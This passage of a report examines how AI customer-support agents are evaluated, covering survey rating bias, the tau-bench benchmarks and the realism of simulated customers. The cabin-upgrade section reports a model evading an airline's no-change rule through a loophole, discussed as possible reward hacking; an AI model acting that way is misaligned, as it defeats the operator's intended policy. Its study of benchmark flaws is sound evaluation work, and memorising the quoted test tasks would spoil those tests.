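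At best, predicted scores correct the bias that comes from only some customers answering the survey. Even a model that predicted ratings perfectly would reproduce customers' mistakes about whether the agent had helped them.

### Who is being rated

Ratings can also depend on the agent's race, sex or accent. Hekman and colleagues studied 113 doctors at the health organisation, using 12,091 patient surveys and three measures of their work: how much they did in a day, how many e-mails they sent to patients, and how often they prescribed recommended heart drugs. The measures didn't differ significantly by race or sex. Male doctors and white doctors got higher ratings if they prescribed the drugs more often, but female doctors and non-white doctors did not. Non-white doctors who did more in a day got lower ratings.

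Only 13 of the doctors were not white, and the researchers couldn't account for accents or ways of speaking. They therefore ran an experiment in which 86 students watched videos of a bookstore employee following a script. Some saw a white man, some a white woman and some a black man. The students rated the woman lower than the white man for the same behaviour. They didn't rate the black man lower overall, but students with a stronger unconscious racial bias, as measured by a reaction-time test, rated him lower. The students also rated the shop lower when the employee was a woman or a black man, although it was the same shop in every video.

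The closest evidence to phone support comes from *'You Lost Me at Hello'* (Wang, Arndt and colleagues, 2012), which reports three studies of accents in call services. Customers gave lower ratings to employees whose accent they viewed negatively, but only when the outcome was bad for the customer. An agent with such an accent who tells a customer they aren't entitled to a refund may therefore be rated lower than a colleague without that accent would be.

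A simpler rating scale may reduce discrimination. Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, studied 69,971 observations from a home services platform. Because the platform used ratings to calculate pay, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned under a five-star scale. The gap disappeared after the platform switched to thumbs up or thumbs down without advance notice. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, by the same researchers, suggests that a slightly biased customer may take one star off a rating for good work but will still choose thumbs up.

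The study covered only male workers, and in support, unlike in home repairs, the customer often never sees the worker. Switching to two options may not lose much information, though, because 85 percent of customers already gave five stars, according to Murray's report on the study for Rice University's business school. The change could also help an agent who asks questions, if customers who find the questions slightly tiresome now give a 4 instead of a 5.

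### Bending the score

Hekman and colleagues cite a finding that more than two-thirds of organisations used satisfaction surveys to set part of employees' pay. The doctors in their study got a 4 percent bonus if their ratings were above average. Such a bonus gives staff a reason to solve problems, but also to influence the rating directly. An agent can tell customers that anything below a 5 counts as a failure, or that her job depends on the rating. This takes a few seconds, whereas finding the cause of a problem may take several minutes.

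An agent who decides which customers get the survey can raise her score more easily by leaving out dissatisfied ones. In the shop example, if she doesn't send it to half of the 50 dissatisfied customers, she gets five good ratings and one bad one, and her score rises from 71 to 83 percent. The health organisation prevented this by choosing the patients and posting the surveys itself.

Organisations can exclude people too, sometimes without meaning to mislead, as the US Social Security Administration did with callers who dealt only with its bot. A company can also choose which ratings count as satisfied. Samsung's satisfaction rate would be 45 percent if only ratings of 5 counted, 68 percent if 4s were included, and 80 percent if 3s were included as well.

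### The effect on an agent who asks questions

In the earlier broadband example, agent A solves 60 percent of problems and agent B, who asks more questions, solves 90 percent. Suppose half the customers whose problem isn't solved don't know it yet when the survey arrives, and response rates are again 10 percent for satisfied customers and 4 percent for the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
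| Problems solved | 60% | 90% |
| Customers satisfied when the survey arrives | 80% | 95% |
| Satisfied customers among those who answer | 91% | 98% |

B's lead shrinks from 30 points to 7. In a set of 24 ratings, A would get about two bad ones on average, and B would get one in every other set, so a manager couldn't reliably tell them apart. If B's questions annoyed about one in six of her otherwise satisfied customers into giving a bad rating, the two agents would get equal survey scores.

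The timing of the survey hurts B most directly, because customers notice her questions at once but may not see the benefit until later, if at all. An agent who asks more questions is also more likely to uncover bad news, for example that a cheaper phone plan won't work on the customer's trip abroad. The customer may then be disappointed with the agent, even though the agent prevented a much worse problem.

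Non-response and random noise don't directly penalise questions. They make good diagnosis harder to detect in the scores, but agent B still comes out ahead on average if both agents' customers answer the survey at the same rates. Racial and gender bias isn't directed at questions either. But if better work doesn't earn some agents better ratings, as Hekman and colleagues found for female and non-white doctors, those agents have less to gain from careful diagnosis when their pay depends on scores. An AI agent in a text chat has no accent, so a company that compares its ratings with those of human staff may be comparing them with scores that bias has lowered.

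The evidence is less clear on whether customers mind being asked questions. In Hong and Potteiger's rated chats, customers tended to give lower ratings when the model scored their effort higher (correlation −0.54). But the model's instructions defined effort as things such as repeated contacts, transfers and having to explain a problem again, all of which a good question can prevent. In Robles's small help-desk study, satisfaction tended to be higher when there was more talk about the problem.

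An agent's questions might also change who answers the survey. A customer who has spent ten minutes working out a problem with an agent may be more inclined to rate her, or may not want to deal with the company any further that day. Neither transcript study compared response rates by how many questions the agent asked.

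## What do simulated-customer benchmarks such as tau-bench test?

Developers can test an AI agent on invented customers. The person who writes the scenario also decides the right result, so these tests avoid a weakness of satisfaction surveys, which rely on customers who may not know whether the agent solved their problem. The best-known tests of this kind are tau-bench and its two successors, from Sierra, which also sells AI support agents. In all three, a language model plays the customer, and the score depends mainly on what happens to the records or the device, regardless of what the customer thinks of the service.

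### A customer with a wrong address

The first version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. One of the shop tasks resembles the boots example. In the hidden scenario, the customer is Mei Patel of 445 Maple Drive. She has just opened an account and placed some orders, but thinks she may have mistyped her address. She wants to correct it in her account and on all her orders. She also wants to swap a jigsaw for the easiest one in stock, because her child is too young for the one she chose. She is polite and brief, and her memory is not very good.

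The agent sees none of this. It has the shop's policy and tools for looking up and changing accounts and orders. Under the policy, it must confirm the customer's identity first and get an explicit yes before it changes anything.

Mei first asks the agent to check the address on her "recent order". The agent finds her account by name and postcode and opens both her orders, which are due to go to 443 Maple Drive. She has mentioned only the jigsaw, so the agent reads her the address on that order. She asks it to correct her account and "the order address", and it does. It then swaps the jigsaw for an easier one and refunds the $7.98 difference. She thanks it and says she needs nothing else.

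Like the boots customer, Mei leaves satisfied. But her other order, worth $1,449.08, is still going to the wrong house. The agent made three of the four expected changes and scored zero, because tau-bench gives no partial credit:

> score = (1 if the final database matches the expected one, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent gave all the required information, otherwise 0)

The second factor matters only in some tasks. In one, a customer asks how much she would save with each of two options, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise, the quality of the conversation doesn't affect the score. An agent could be curt, or ask for an order number it could have looked up, and still get full marks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could even pass after processing a return without getting the confirmation the policy requires.

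Mei's task rewards a kind of diagnostic work. She never mentioned the second order, but the agent had already read the wrong address on it and could have asked whether to correct that one too. Real customers also forget to mention things, though the simulated customer arguably played her part badly, since her instructions covered all her orders and she asked about only one.

Another shop task rewards asking "Is there something else?" before acting. A customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order, and the agent can make only one exchange per order. He opens by saying he has "a couple of exchanges" to make. The agent exchanges the keyboard as soon as he describes it, and the tool then rejects the thermostat exchange.

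In a third task, the customer wants a dimmer desk lamp. The agent offers two lamps as matches, but one is as bright as hers. She picks that one and confirms the exchange, but the database check detects the mistake.

Most failures had less to do with understanding the customer than with getting details right and following policy. Yao and colleagues examined 36 conversations in which GPT-4o, the best model they tested, failed. In 56 percent of them, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave wrong or incomplete information. In 25 percent it made a decision that broke the policy, and in 19 percent it dealt with only part of what the customer wanted.

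### Succeeding every time

Language models vary their wording, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. If the agent tries each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

> pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

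C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k from all n. Their ratio is the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, pass^1 is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and pass^4 is 15 ÷ 70, or about 0.21. An older measure, pass@k, gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the best. In this example pass@4 is 1, because only two attempts failed and any group of four must include a success.

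GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent. Each customer normally gets one attempt, so the share of customers who get the right result is still 61 percent. Pass^k helps show how the failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 0.75 for every k. One that solves every task in 6 of 8 attempts also scores 0.75 for k = 1, but 0.21 for k = 4. A company using the first agent can find out which requests it fails and send those to people, whereas the second agent could fail on any request.

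### A customer who has to press the buttons

In the first version, only the agent can change anything, while the customer supplies information and agrees to changes. This suits a shop better than technical support, where the fault is often in a device that the agent can't operate. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a mobile phone company whose simulated customers have a simulated phone. The phone has 15 functions for checking its state, such as the status bar or the SIM card, and 15 for changing it.

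A complaint in this test can have many causes. If a customer has no mobile data, she may have airplane mode on, mobile data switched off or no data allowance left. If she is abroad, roaming may be off on her phone or on her line. If her data is slow, the cause may be a data-saving mode, a poor VPN connection or a setting that keeps the phone on an old network. The agent can look up her allowance and whether her line permits roaming, but it has to ask her to check the phone. Barres and colleagues combined such faults into 2,285 possible tasks and selected 114.

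In one task, John Smith reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. The scenario is set up with airplane mode on and the SIM card unseated. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. He checks, and the phone shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. He tells the agent only that airplane mode is on and that he has no signal, because the agent didn't ask about the SIM card. He turns airplane mode off but still has no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card and has him take it out and put it back, which restores the signal.

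Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a customer, giving the agent control of the phone. In John's case, that agent found the invalid SIM card in its first check. GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the tasks when it had to guide a customer, 18 percentage points fewer than when it worked alone. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42 percent when guiding a customer, a drop of 25 points. Guiding a customer wasn't the only difference, because the agent working alone also received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as solving it, so it didn't need to ask for that information.

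Agents tended to do worse with a customer described as a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and shares information only when specifically asked. They did better with a 41-year-old office administrator who gives detailed feedback on each step. However, customers with no description were at least as hard to help as the librarian, so the results don't show simply that less confident customers take more skill to help.

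These scores rose quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 98.2 percent on the phone tasks, compared with 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, released a few months earlier. Anthropic added instructions to the prompts, including one to stop the simulated customer from ending conversations wrongly, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Barres and colleagues.

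An agent with a near-perfect score can guide a cooperative customer through a known set of causes. The policy document lists the common causes, with the check and fix for each, so the agent doesn't have to think of unlisted ones. It also doesn't have to be quick, because the test checks only whether the phone works at the end. An agent that has the customer try every fix in the manual can score as well as one that finds the fault with two good questions.

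### Finding the right rule, and hearing the customer

In March 2026, Sierra released a third version with two new parts. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which is set in a bank. The agent has to search 698 documents for the rules it needs, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. The average task requires about 19 documents and 10 tool calls.

Several of the 97 tasks require the agent to distinguish what a customer asks for from what the customer needs. In one, a customer who has lost his wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions mean the agent should cancel it. In another, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent must consider both requests before acting on either.

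GPT-5.2 had the best result at launch, 25.5 percent. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score, by Claude Opus 4.5, was still only 39.7 percent, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Shi and colleagues also used language models to sort the failures by cause. About 23 percent involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed she meant credit cards, although other accounts had referral bonuses too. About 4 percent came from believing the customer too readily. In one case, a customer claimed that the bank had approved all his disputes, and many agents credited him even though the system had just shown that one was under review.

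The other new part tests voice agents with simulated callers who interrupt, speak with accents and phone from noisy places. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement reports that voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51 percent of tasks with clear audio and 26 to 38 percent in realistic conditions. Text agents completed about 54 percent without extended reasoning and about 85 percent with it. The most common obstacle was confirming the caller's identity. If an agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't find the account, and the later steps fail. Careful questioning by phone therefore has to start with reading back spellings, even though this has little to do with the caller's underlying needs.

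The table compares the scores at launch with later ones.

| Setting | Score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 61% (GPT-4o) | 89% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Airline | 35% (GPT-4o) | 70% (Claude Opus 4.5), or 88% on corrected tasks |
| Phone company | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 98% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Bank | 26% (GPT-5.2) | 51% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

The later scores in the first three rows date from November 2025 and come from Anthropic. The bank score is more recent and comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. The firm scores xAI's Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 less than one point below Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. The best score on the bank tasks has roughly doubled since launch, though Artificial Analysis's set-up may differ from that of Shi and colleagues. The leading models on the firm's list still fail about half of the tasks.

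### The cabin upgrade

Comparing databases works only if each scenario has one right ending. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those with little or no success, to remove any ambiguity that could lead to a different result. But an agent can still find an ending that the scenario's writer didn't think of.

In one of the airline tasks, a distressed customer wanted to fly two days later than he had booked, but he had a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy doesn't allow flight changes on such tickets, so the expected result was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out that the policy lets any customer change cabin, and lets customers in the higher cabins change flights, so it could upgrade him first and then move his flights. The test marked this as a failure.

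Anthropic's customer announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and presents it as the kind of creative problem solving that makes the model useful. It adds that finding a way around intended limits could, in other contexts, count as reward hacking, or satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. The system card is more critical. It describes the upgrade as a loophole that leads to an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent", and the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions.

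One reason to favour the first account is that the model looked past the literal request. The customer asked for a change that his ticket didn't allow, but he needed to travel two days later, and the model found a way to arrange that through steps the policy permits. He would also have to pay the difference in fare. If the airline bars changes on cheap tickets so that people who want flexibility will pay more, he would be doing so, and the airline would lose little.

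That argument fails if the model then moves the customer back to the cheaper cabin. In the version of the policy that Barres and colleagues print, a customer who moves to a cheaper cabin gets the difference back, so he could end up with new flights on a ticket that nobody is supposed to change, at little or no extra cost. Any customer could do the same, so the rule would be worthless to the airline.

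The system card describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted. But Yao and colleagues use almost the same steps as an example of a good answer. Their customer can't change her basic economy flight, so the agent offers to cancel it and book another, which the policy allows because she booked less than 24 hours ago. Anthropic doesn't say whether the policy allowed the cancellations in its tests.

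In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the system card, TheZvi responds to the question of whether this behaviour was misaligned by asking whom the model should be aligned to. A support agent works for the company but is supposed to help the customer, and here the two may want different things. A human agent who was unsure what the airline intended could ask a supervisor. In these tests, the model can transfer the customer to a person only if it can't handle the request itself, so it has no good way to ask the airline a clarifying question. Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent changes by any route. An agent has a better chance of telling a helpful solution from an evasion if the company writes down the reason for a rule as well as the rule itself.

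### Errors in the tests

The cabin upgrade was one of several problems with the airline tasks. After Anthropic corrected faults in their set-up and scoring, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70.0 to 77.4 percent. The corrections thus turned a near tie into a gap of about ten points, and Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models. Anthropic has an interest in corrections that favour its newest model, but it submitted them to Sierra for review. Sierra included several of them in the third version, along with many fixes from an audit by Amazon. Some of these fixes replaced expected actions that were wrong.

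Researchers at Princeton, who run a public leaderboard for AI agents called HAL, made their own clean version of the airline set, which keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. According to HAL's *Provider* page for Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8 percent on the original set and 71.8 percent on the clean one. Some of this gain may have come from removing tasks that were difficult as well as faulty. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1 percent on the clean set.

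Small tests also give imprecise results. On the *TAU-bench Airline* page of Princeton's HAL, which uses the original tasks, GPT-5 scored 30 percent and the older GPT-4.1 scored 36 percent. The difference is three tasks out of 50, and a single run of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

The scoring can also reward an agent that does nothing. When the right response is to refuse a request, the expected final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that answers every message with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" therefore passes these tasks, unless it also has to supply some information. If a fifth of a test's tasks required only a refusal, this agent would score 20 percent without diagnosing anything. It would also beat a better agent on those tasks where a creative solution counts as a failure. Anyone using such a test can measure the problem by running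 an agent that does nothing and reporting its score beside the others.

Shi and colleagues ran a similar check on the bank tasks by testing agents without access to the documents. These agents solved only about 2 percent of the tasks, which matches the two tasks where the right response is to avoid making up an answer. To solve a bank task, an agent therefore nearly always has to find and use the right information.

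### Needs that the scenario leaves out

All three versions reward an agent for collecting the details it needs, checking the records, and finding a cause that the author wrote into the scenario. They can also reward it for noticing something the customer forgot to mention, as with Mei's second order, but only if the author included that need in the expected result.

Suppose the boots customer appeared in the shop tasks with the scenario "You want to cancel your order." The expected database would show a cancelled order. If the agent asked what had gone wrong, she would have no address problem to report. The agent would then cancel the order and get the same score as an agent that hadn't asked.

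The shop's policy requires the agent to ask why a customer is cancelling, but it accepts only two reasons, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake". A customer whose order has the wrong address might well choose the second, and the agent could then cancel an order whose address it was allowed to correct. The agent asks the question to fill in a field, and can do so without learning anything about the customer's need.

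Questions outside the script can even do harm. Barres and colleagues instruct the simulated customer to treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown, and to end the conversation if the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue. For example, a customer might want a cheaper phone plan before flying to Turkey. Under the phone company's policy, the agent changes a plan by identifying the line, letting the customer choose a plan, confirming the price and making the change. Also asking about travel can help the agent only if the scenario includes a trip.

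The tests also give an agent little reason to avoid needless questions. Yao and colleagues allow up to 30 messages and tool calls per task, and an agent that uses 29 scores as well as one that uses 6. On the bank tasks, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long. Shi and colleagues argue that developers should measure efficiency as well as success.

The same scoring method could test for the boots customer's need, using a scenario in which she asks to cancel and mentions the address only if the agent asks what is wrong. The expected database would show the order still active, with the new address. Shi and colleagues already use such conditional instructions. In one of their examples, a customer who has lost three debit cards reveals that one was in a jacket pocket, but only after the agent has frozen all three. For a fair test, the shop would also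 need scenarios in which the customer makes the same request and really does want to cancel. Otherwise, an agent could pass by assuming that every cancellation request is a mistake.

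## How closely do simulated customers resemble real ones?

Such a test depends on the simulated customer keeping the address problem to herself until the agent asks, and then answering much as a real customer would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks from the first version of tau-bench, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

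The participants lived in the United States, and 89 percent mainly spoke English. Each read a scenario beside a chat window, played the customer in it, and answered a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered every task, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from one another as well as from the models. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest one.

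### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them concern how the customer behaves. Each covers several features, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word, and scores each feature like this:

> score = 200 × smaller value ÷ (model's value + people's value)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0 percent of its messages and people used them in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of 48, where 100 would mean equal values. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the highest index, and how closely the groups of people matched one another.

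| Part of the index | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | How many identifiers the customer gives, and how much she writes at the start | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | How often the customer hedges, sounds certain, objects or asks something | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
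| Task outcomes | The agent's success rate on easier and harder tasks | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Answers to the survey | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

More capable models don't necessarily simulate customers more realistically. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

The behavioural scores rely on word lists and simple patterns, so they are sometimes wrong. A customer who writes "I'd like the red one instead" counts as having changed her plan, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. A more serious limitation for testing support agents is that the clarification score covers the customer's own doubts and questions, but not how she answers the agent's questions. A model could therefore score 100 and still be a poor choice for testing clarifying questions.

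### Details that come too early

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with two opening lines. A simulated customer often starts by giving her full name, email address, order number and order date. A real one typically writes, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". The agent can find the first customer's order immediately, but it has to ask the second for more information. An agent that never asks questions would do well with the first customer and fail the second.

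Differences between simulated and real customers can change which of two agents looks better. Suppose a task depends on a detail that real customers volunteer 40 percent of the time and simulated customers volunteer 90 percent. One agent asks for the detail when it is missing, and the other guesses.

| | Agent that asks | Agent that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the customer volunteers the detail | 90% | 95% |
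| Success when she doesn't | 85% | 45% |
| Overall, with real customers | 87% | 65% |
| Overall, with simulated customers | 89.5% | 90% |

With these invented numbers, a developer who tested only on simulated customers would choose the agent that guesses.

The published evidence that simulated customers reveal more at the start is weaker than the two opening lines suggest. One measure is the share of a customer's words that come in her first two messages. In a comparison on 50 tasks, that share was 43 percent for GPT-5-mini and 32 percent for people, but a customer who finishes in three messages will have a high share whatever she writes. In one pair of transcripts, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer returning an air purifier. Both gave a name and postcode only when the agent asked. GPT-4o finished in three messages and the person took eight, but the person ran into an error while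 confirming his identity. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses a better measure, the share of necessary identifiers, such as order numbers, that the customer gives in her first message.

### Obeying the scenario

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) provide more direct evidence of how early disclosure affects an agent's questions. They had seven language models play the customers in 375 tasks from the current tau-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. They then checked whether each model followed its instructions, which tell the simulated customer not to give a piece of information until the agent asks for it. One simulated phone company customer instead opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."

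The simulated customers' most common fault was volunteering too much information (480 cases), but this changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average. Straying from the scenario's goal was rarer (134 cases) and lowered the success rate by about 52 points. In successful conversations, however, the agent did less diagnostic work when the customer had volunteered too much, making about one fewer record lookup or change and asking 0.26 fewer questions on average.

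Some simulated customers also made things up. One said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. Another said a picture message had gone through, although nothing on the simulated phone showed this and the last check had failed. In 24.4 percent of the successful conversations, the simulated customer broke its instructions at least once. The same agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent, depending on which model played the customer.

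Jain and Sandhu stress that they measure obedience rather than realism. A real customer may well give her name and phone number at once because she expects the agent to need them. A simulated customer who does the same breaks the rules but behaves realistically. One who reveals nothing until asked could make clarifying questions look more useful than they are. Real customers also sometimes say they have restarted a router when they haven't. A developer can write that into a scenario, but if the model improvises it, the developer may blame the agent for a failure the simulated customer caused.

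The measure of obedience is imperfect too. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them. A separate check of the phone tasks found 54 conversations in which the customer skipped a necessary step on the phone, and 23 of these had passed every criterion.

### When the score and the customer disagree

In Zhou and colleagues' surveys, the people playing the customer judged 70.6 percent of the failed conversations successful, and 33 percent of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. So passed conversations were no more likely to satisfy them than failed ones. Their views on the agent's efficiency and on how many questions it asked were also nearly the same for both groups.

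Often the customer can't see the mistake, as with Mei Patel's second order, and the database check is then the more reliable measure.

In other cases the person may be right, because the task's expected result was wrong or the agent found a solution that the task's author didn't foresee. A pass can also mean either that the agent gave the customer what she wanted or that it correctly refused her. People could mark a task as blocked by a policy that the agent had clearly explained, and 81 percent of the conversations they marked this way had passed.

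The participants also had nothing at stake. Unlike real customers, they would not receive the items they chose, so a participant who wanted to finish the task could accept a lamp that only roughly matched the scenario. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require reading the disputed conversations alongside the scenarios and the final databases.

A language model's answers to the survey also differ from people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

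### Whose behaviour the models match

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Before involving people, they changed only the model playing the customer in the 115 shop tasks. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulated customer thus moved the same agent's score by nearly 9 points, a difference that could decide which of two agents a company buys.

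The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and recruited about 40 people for most groups. The table gives the results for participants aged 18 to 34. The last column is the average difference between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers at each difficulty level.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average difference, in percentage points |
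|---|---|---|
| White Americans, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Kenyans | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigerians | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Black Americans, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| Indians | 46.2% | 18.9 |

Across all ages, the difference was 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Because one group was entirely Black and the other entirely White, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

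Some of the mismatch comes from the method. Seshadri and colleagues set each task's difficulty by running it five times with a simulated customer. A task that the agent solves 20 percent of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the "0 percent" level. The agent would then appear to do better with people than with simulated customers, even if there were no real difference. This inflates the figures for every group, so it is unlikely to explain why simulated customers match some groups less closely than others.

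The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They traced 62.2 percent of the failures with people to the customer, compared with 40.0 percent of those with simulated customers. A person might misread the scenario or carry out only part of it. Real customers forget things too, and an agent that asks about them could prevent some of these failures. But the people in the study learned their problem from a panel beside the chat window, so role-play may add mistakes that real customers wouldn't make. The 63.6 percent success rate with people in the larger study may therefore underestimate the rate for real customers. But Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a language model rated as good role-play, which may have raised the rate by removing some of the most difficult customers.

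Changing the simulator's instructions has had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to be less polite, it matched Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English more closely, but Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English less closely. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

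### Customers who leave

A person who is paid to play a customer won't lose interest and disappear the way a real customer might. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the beginning of a conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with what the customer actually wrote.

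The model imitated buyers almost exactly but did worse with people who didn't buy. Non-buyers resisted the agent in 25.1 percent of their real messages but only 13.5 percent of the simulated ones, and they seemed to be considering the purchase in 21.9 percent of real messages and 40.1 percent of simulated ones. Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient made the simulated customers less keen on average, but it made some buyers too reluctant. A language model also labelled all the messages, though Chen got a similar result with a different model.

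Support customers usually have a stronger reason to stay in the conversation, because they want something fixed. Still, some will ignore a question or close the chat, which makes asking less worthwhile. Simulations overstate the value of asking when the customer always answers, and understate it when the customer volunteers the details. Nobody has measured which error is larger in support.

### Models trained to play customers

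Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or to sound human. The models scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and one sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Later models have done better. For *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly at Meta trained a small model on millions of examples from human conversations with AI assistants, then on 2,155 conversations in which people had explained the thinking behind their messages. Finally, they trained it on 13 difficult behaviours in support scenarios, such as refusing to answer a clarifying question or judging a reply by a standard the customer never mentioned.

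On a five-part version of the index that leaves out the survey ratings, MIMESIS scored 80.2, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5, 80.4 for Osim-8B, another trained simulator, and 91.8 for people. Without the practice in difficult behaviours, MIMESIS scored 73.9. MIMESIS had its clearest advantage in task outcomes. The agent's success rates with MIMESIS differed from its success rates with people by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5.

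That advantage may be smaller than it looks. Phan and colleagues used a GPT-5.5 agent and state that it succeeds with people 63.6 percent of the time, but the earlier study reported that figure for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.5 does better with people than GPT-5.2 does, a simulator with which it succeeds only about as often as the old figure is too difficult. In another test, a language model could tell MIMESIS's conversations from human ones about 89 percent of the time. Agents trained with MIMESIS did better with nine other simulated users, but the researchers didn't test them with people.

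Asking readers whether a conversation seems realistic is an easier test, because they can find it believable without noticing, for example, that the customer revealed her order number too soon. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with experience in service work rated the realism of simulated complainants at 4.12 out of 5 on average.

A simulator can also pass statistical comparisons while getting individual customers wrong. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is a separate study of people who use AI to build things such as apps and games. The researchers planted ten faults in simulated users, including pursuing the wrong goal and approving broken work. Three earlier sets of tests each caught only five or six of the faults. The researchers' own tests caught all ten, partly because they compare each simulated user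 with the person it represents.

### What simulation is good for

Simulated customers are cheap. In *UserProxyBench*, using one of the models that followed instructions better to play the customer cost about 1.75 cents per conversation, or under $7 for all 375 tasks, not counting the cost of running the agent. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, one run of 375 tasks would take nearly 60 hours of participants' time, and a developer may want to repeat the test after every change to the agent.

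Replaying old transcripts also takes few resources, but it can't show how a customer would answer a new question. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded reply such as "that one" may make no sense if the new agent asks something different. A simulated customer can respond to whatever the agent writes.

Zhou and colleagues defend simulation for quick, repeatable experiments and for comparing agents broadly. That is reasonable if a lenient simulated customer helps every agent about equally, but an agent that never asks questions may benefit more than the others. Neither of the studies that had people play the customer in tau-bench tasks could test this, because each paired them with only one agent.

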